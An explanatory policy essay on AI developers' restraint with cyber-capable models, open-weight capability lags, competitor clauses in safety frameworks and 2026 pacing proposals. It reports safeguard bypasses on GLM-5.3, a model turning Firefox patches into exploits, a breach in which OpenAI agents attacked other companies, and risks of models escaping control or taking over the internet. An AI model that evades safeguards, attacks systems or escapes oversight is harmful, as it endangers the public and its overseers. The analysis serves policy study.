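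Yet Z.ai also held back at first. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that only selected security partners could use GLM-5.3 in August. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Fable 5. Z.ai published the model's parameters after two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anthropic's example may have helped make such a delay normal, but two weeks is very little time to fix flaws in software around the world.

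Unlike Google after ChatGPT's release, Anthropic kept its restrictions after Z.ai's release, although on October 6 it opened a wider programme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access. Anthropic could wait because most customers want a model for programming and office work, and Fable already served them. Google had no such substitute for a chatbot in 2022.

### How much time restraint can buy

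In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic in September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) said that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. In their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic sells competing models, so it has an interest in stressing the dangers of free ones, but AISI gives the same general reason for concern: once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it or stop them from removing its safeguards.

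If GLM-5.3 is the right comparison, attackers had to wait a little under five months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for the research group Epoch AI, gives a longer estimate. On Epoch's index of cyber capabilities, GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months before August, in January or February, when Mythos Preview did not yet exist. If the same lag applies from April, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview in October or November. Both estimates could be right, since a model may be able to build a complete exploit and still score lower across a range of tests.

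Other estimates compare different models or abilities. AISI's estimate covers two earlier open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) give figures for general ability.

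| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days for the best model |

How much time Anthropic's restraint gave defenders depended on what other companies released. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April with few safeguards, attackers would have had it immediately, so restricting it gave defenders the whole five to seven months of the lag. But if OpenAI had released an equally capable model in April without safeguards, Anthropic's restraint would have given defenders a few weeks at most. The delay lasted as long as it did because the other leading companies also limited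 their models' use for cyberattacks, and any one of them could have ended it by not doing so.

Withholding a model may also lengthen the lag, because competitors often train cheaper models on the answers of better ones and can't do this without access. But the announcement told every competitor what was possible, which can speed them up, as Ding's model shows.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argues that governments no longer believe they can keep these capabilities from malicious users. That is a good argument against relying on restraint for years, but a weaker one against a delay of months if defenders use the time. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws before comparable models were freely available. But those flaws still have to be fixed, and AISI's figures suggest the time available has shrunk since 2025. Open models also cost attackers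 less to use. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

A wave of serious flaws came to light that autumn, and some people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026) describes it in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* as the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise. He also thinks reports of overworked security teams may mean the system is working, as more people try to repair the internet. The number of disclosed flaws can't show whether it is working, because the number rises whether defenders or attackers find them.

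A software flaw can remain dangerous after developers have written a fix. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in the browser's code but had not yet sent them to users. Attackers with such a model can therefore use a published fix to work out how to exploit the flaw, so a head start for defenders has to last until the update reaches users' computers.

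## Safety policies that depend on what competitors do

Anthropic chose to restrict Claude Mythos Preview, although its safety policy did not require it to. Companies can also commit to safeguards in advance, and most leading AI developers have published a safety framework that sets out which safeguards particular capabilities require before training or release. These commitments should make reputation a stronger restraint, because outsiders can see when a company breaks them. But several developers have made their commitments depend on what their rivals do.

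### What a public promise adds

Customers can rarely tell how carefully a company tested a model before releasing it. If the company has made a written promise, journalists and employees can check its conduct against that promise, and a company that breaks it looks dishonest as well as careless. Customers may then doubt the company's promises to them, even if the release harmed only bystanders.

Suppose a company would gain 100 by releasing a model with weak safeguards, but would face an expected legal cost of 20 and a reputational penalty of 30. Waiting is worth 40. Releasing is worth 50, so the company releases. If it had promised to wait, and breaking the promise would add a penalty of 25, releasing would be worth only 25 and the company would wait. Now suppose a rival releases a similar model and the ordinary reputational penalty falls from 30 to 20.

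| | No promise | Unconditional promise | Promise that lapses if a rival releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing before the rival | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Releasing after the rival | 60 | 35 | 60 |

If waiting is still worth 40, the company with the unconditional promise keeps waiting, while the one with the conditional promise releases. The condition removes the extra penalty when competition makes that penalty most useful.

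Promises can also attract staff. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, which then "become much more interested" in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects some candidates praise the practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate its importance.

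Reputation can't enforce a safety policy if outsiders can't see breaches. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) lists several small lapses from the policy's first year. The company finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, but outsiders would probably not have known about them if the company hadn't disclosed them.

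### Clauses about competitors

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), examined the 13 safety frameworks that existed in October 2025. At least six of them, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models.

Measuring marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, is often sensible, but the result depends on the baseline. A rival's careless release doesn't affect the result if a company compares its new model with the AI of 2023, but if the baseline is what rivals offer today, each careless release makes the next model look safer. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more people.

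OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no such clause. The second, published in April 2025 and still current that October, covers the case where another developer has a model with dangerous capabilities but lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards for that capability, but only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It rigorously confirms that the other developer has done this.
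2. It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.
5. It shares information to support that claim.

The public acknowledgement matters most for reputation, since it lets customers and staff react. The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer prevents a spiral in which each company undercuts the last, but it can still permit a large drop. If OpenAI blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a rival blocks 80%, OpenAI could go down to 81% and still be more protective, though it would let through 19 times as many dangerous requests as before. OpenAI itself would have to judge that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

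Google DeepMind's wording has changed twice. Its first framework, from May 2024, did not mention competitors' models in this way. In February 2025 the company wrote that whether it adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. In September 2025 it removed that sentence but kept a narrower version, under which it may relax its security against theft for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security. It also noted that some safeguards do society little good unless the whole industry applies them.

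The narrower version is easier to defend, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a similar one is free to download. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers also appears to let companies compare their security with that of open models, though it is less clear whether they may do the same for other safeguards.

Meta's framework, from February 2025, goes furthest in comparing a model with others. A model reaches Meta's "critical" level only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this definition allows the replacement excuse, since two companies with equally dangerous models could each decide that its own was not critical because the other's could cause the same catastrophe. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition. Microsoft and Amazon ask how much a model adds to tools already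 available, which for Microsoft explicitly include open-weight models.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). It made only one exception concerning rivals, for an extreme emergency such as a bad actor racing towards an imminent global catastrophe, and even then Anthropic would act only after consulting governments.

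| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pledge to pause, with an exception for an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | May lower safeguards if a rival lacks equivalent ones; full tests every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | More detailed thresholds for weapons and automated AI research |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
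| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the pledge to pause; separates Anthropic's own plans from advice to the industry |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | States more clearly that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Lets an oversight trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revises the threshold for automated research; fewer staff must receive unredacted risk reports |

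The October 2024 clause was much broader than the emergency exception. If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because doing so would add only a little risk. It would then admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) began by describing the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

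Version 2.2 relaxed the security standard eight days before Anthropic first activated it. Anthropic said that the dangers did not depend much on an insider stealing the model. The timing still suggests that a company that can rewrite its promises is most tempted to do so just before it has to keep them.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. It now lists safeguards it will maintain whatever its rivals do, such as its existing protections against helping people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. Stronger measures, including security against most government-backed thieves, became recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company used to promise strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if rivals did not keep up, whereas it now promises weaker ones and will strengthen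 them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives the main reason for making safety policies depend on what competitors do. If one developer paused and the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made little sense to make promises alone if competitors were "blazing ahead".

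Anthropic's argument that restraint could make things worse goes further than the replacement excuse, which holds only that restraint changes nothing. The argument requires that rivals not slow down much when Anthropic does, and that Anthropic need to be among the leading companies to do useful safety work. The economic models of AI races disagree on the first point. On the second, Amodei has since written that the Race to the Top works to some extent even for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully. A pause of a few months could therefore reduce Anthropic's influence somewhat without ending it.

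Competition wasn't the only reason Anthropic changed its policy. In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) said that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, and a RAND Corporation report concluding that no company could yet protect a model from the most capable governments. Even a company without rivals might have been unable to keep some of the promises in the old policy.

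The pledge also gave Anthropic a reason to overlook danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 then replaced that threshold with a much higher one. There is no evidence that Anthropic misjudged Opus 4.6, and it published a report on the model's risks anyway.

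### What Anthropic promises if rivals are careful

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an appendix that covers three scenarios involving competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that double the speed of AI progress.

| Scenario | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
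| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
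| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

In the appendix, Anthropic makes no promise for the case where it has no clear lead and at least one close competitor is careless, or where it can't tell. This is the most likely case. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), and a single competitor with weak or unknown safeguards is enough to rule out the second scenario.

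Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. If a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead despite high risk, Anthropic must publish what it knows about those rivals' models and safeguards. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must also approve the report. Under the 2024 clause, Anthropic promised only to acknowledge the overall risk and lobby for regulation. Its policy page, updated on December 2, still listed version 3.4 as current (Anthropic, 2026).

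### The charge of a broken promise

Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues that people relied on the old pledge and that Anthropic benefited from their trust. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger once scolded someone for doubting the pledge, writing that the conditions for a pause were "very clear".

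Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had expected some people to be upset. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, posted the day Anthropic released version 3.0, he wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the policy was a binding promise. Reputation depends on that impression, since few customers or recruits read the policy's caveats.

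Even the critics did not want Anthropic to keep the pledge simply because it had promised to. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable", but said that a company that breaks promises should still be held accountable. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for announcing the change before it needed the exception. Williams and Freund reached a similar conclusion because they thought that if Anthropic had kept the pledge and then invoked the 2024 clause, it would have been tempted to argue that it was adding little risk even when that was untrue. They feared that other companies would now weaken their own promises without publishing more about their risks in return.

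The old policy had some effect before Anthropic abandoned the pledge. The company says the policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

### What the change cost Anthropic

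Nobody appears to have measured whether Anthropic's change of policy hurt its business. The company was still private in February, so there was no share price to study. It also published version 3.0 of the policy on the day the defence secretary gave it an ultimatum over military use of Claude. Within days that dispute had brought Anthropic new users and frightened some business customers, so sales figures from those weeks can't isolate the effect of the policy change.

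Some people did lose trust in Anthropic, but later protests are hard to attribute to the policy. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company during 2026. More than 100 protesters gathered at its headquarters on the day it went public in November. They mainly objected to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors.

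On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Investors may have been rewarding caution, but they may instead have been reacting to rumours that weekend of a breakthrough in defeating encryption, or to a rise in the whole market. They evidently did not punish the delay much.

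The delay also tests the sceptics' view. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. No rule forced Anthropic to wait, so either conscience or reputation can restrain it for six weeks without a binding pledge.

### Does matching a rival add no risk?

The case for these clauses is that strict safeguards are wasted if anyone can get the same help from a less careful company. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues say this is true only if attackers know about the more dangerous model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

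An attacker may not know which model is the most dangerous and may use the best-known one. A free model can also require expensive hardware and some skill to run. Suppose 100 people want to use AI for an attack. Sixty have found a rival's unprotected model, and the other 40 keep trying a famous chatbot that refuses to help. If the chatbot's maker lowers its safeguards to match the rival's, the number of people who get help rises from 60 to 100.

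Comparing one company's model with another's can miss the danger of using them together. Suppose an attack has two steps. One model completes the first step 90% of the time and the second 20% of the time, while another completes the first 20% of the time and the second 90% of the time. An attacker who uses either model alone succeeds 18% of the time, so each company could truthfully say that its model is no more dangerous than the other's. An attacker who uses each model for the step it does better succeeds 81% of the time.

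Accidental harm is different because ordinary users don't seek out the model with the weakest safeguards. They use whichever one they already have, and some are harmed, for example by following bad medical advice. Suppose a careless company has 10 million users and its chatbot seriously harms 10 per million each year, while a careful company has 100 million users and its chatbot seriously harms one per million.

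| | Harmed by the careless company | Harmed by the careful company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The careful company keeps its safeguards | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| It lowers them to match | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

If the careful company matches its rival, its product is no worse than what is already on the market, but total harm rises more than fivefold, to 1,100 people. Even if strict safeguards drove 30 million of its users to the careless company, 70 people would come to harm at the careful company and 400 at the careless one, for a total of 470, which is less than half of 1,100.

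The risk of losing control of an AI model also increases with the number of models. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. With six such models, it is nearly 6%. Escaped models could also make matters worse by helping each other.

A company must also judge its rival correctly. Anthropic was unsure whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed one of its own thresholds, so it would have even more trouble judging a competitor's model from the outside. Some safeguards are secret, and a company that wants to cut its own has a motive to underestimate its rival's. Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If companies accept ten successive 5% increases because each seems too small to matter, the risk ends up 63% higher.

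Courts may not accept the comparison either. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who breathes asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused cancer. Each owner could say the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some places would hold them all liable. An AI company that adopts a safeguard and later removes it would also struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen the harm.

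### Joint promises in the chemical industry

If companies weaken their promises because rivals have not made the same ones, a joint promise might hold better. American chemical makers tried this after a gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In the late 1980s their trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes on areas such as pollution, plant safety and transport. The association required its members to sign up but had no explicit penalties for those that fell short.

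The management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare chemical plants with others of similar size in the same line of business. Emissions fell across the industry, but members improved more slowly than non-members. A careless company could benefit from the programme's reputation without improving, and customers could not easily tell it from the others.

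Companies chose whether to join, so the comparison can't prove that the programme itself slowed them down. Companies with worse records may have had more reason to want its good name. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later tried to correct for such differences. They also found that members' plants polluted more than similar plants outside the programme, but had fewer accidents. An explosion is visible, damages the company's own plant and hurts its own workers, so companies may have kept the parts of the promise that served their own interests and neglected the rest.

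This is a discouraging precedent for joint AI promises that lack inspections or penalties. A few large AI developers can watch each other more easily than hundreds of chemical companies can, but the developers have more to gain by moving first.

### The proposals of 2026

The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, Anthropic's chief executive agreed that AI was advancing too fast. He cited AI's growing role in building its successors and the breach in which OpenAI's agents attacked other companies. He feared that a more capable group of agents that was just as badly aligned could take over the internet within six to 12 months.

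Amodei's plan has three parts. Each developer would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would negotiate with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed on its own to giving evaluators this access and has begun working with them. Evaluators would make broken promises easier to detect, as supervisors working inside a bank do. Limits on speed are harder because an agreement between competitors to slow down could violate antitrust law, so Amodei wants government support for such an agreement.

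In November, Dario Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would limit the pace of development. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, which Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers hopelessly short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

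David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", the term for an industry shaping regulation to suit itself, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Rules often favour large companies because much of the cost of complying is fixed. If audits and assessments cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million.

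Several details of Amodei's plan count against the charge. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm, although a company seeking protection would normally want less liability. A compulsory wait also hurts the leader most, because it gives others time to catch up. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary costs. The charge would be stronger if the final law applied the same expensive requirements to every developer. Amodei could be right about the danger even if Anthropic stood to profit from the rules.

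The most concrete joint promise so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on September 29. On December 3 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who would need to know what to check.

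The accord has some advantages over Responsible Care. It has only six signatories and a fixed date, so anyone can see which companies have failed to hire an auditor, and the auditors may find problems that outsiders would miss. The government could also punish a signatory that broke its word, for instance by withholding contracts, though in the Pentagon dispute it used that power against a company that wanted to keep limits. None of the six is a Chinese developer. Unless the January standards forbid it, a signatory could still invoke the competitor clause in its own safety framework after a careless release by a Chinese company.
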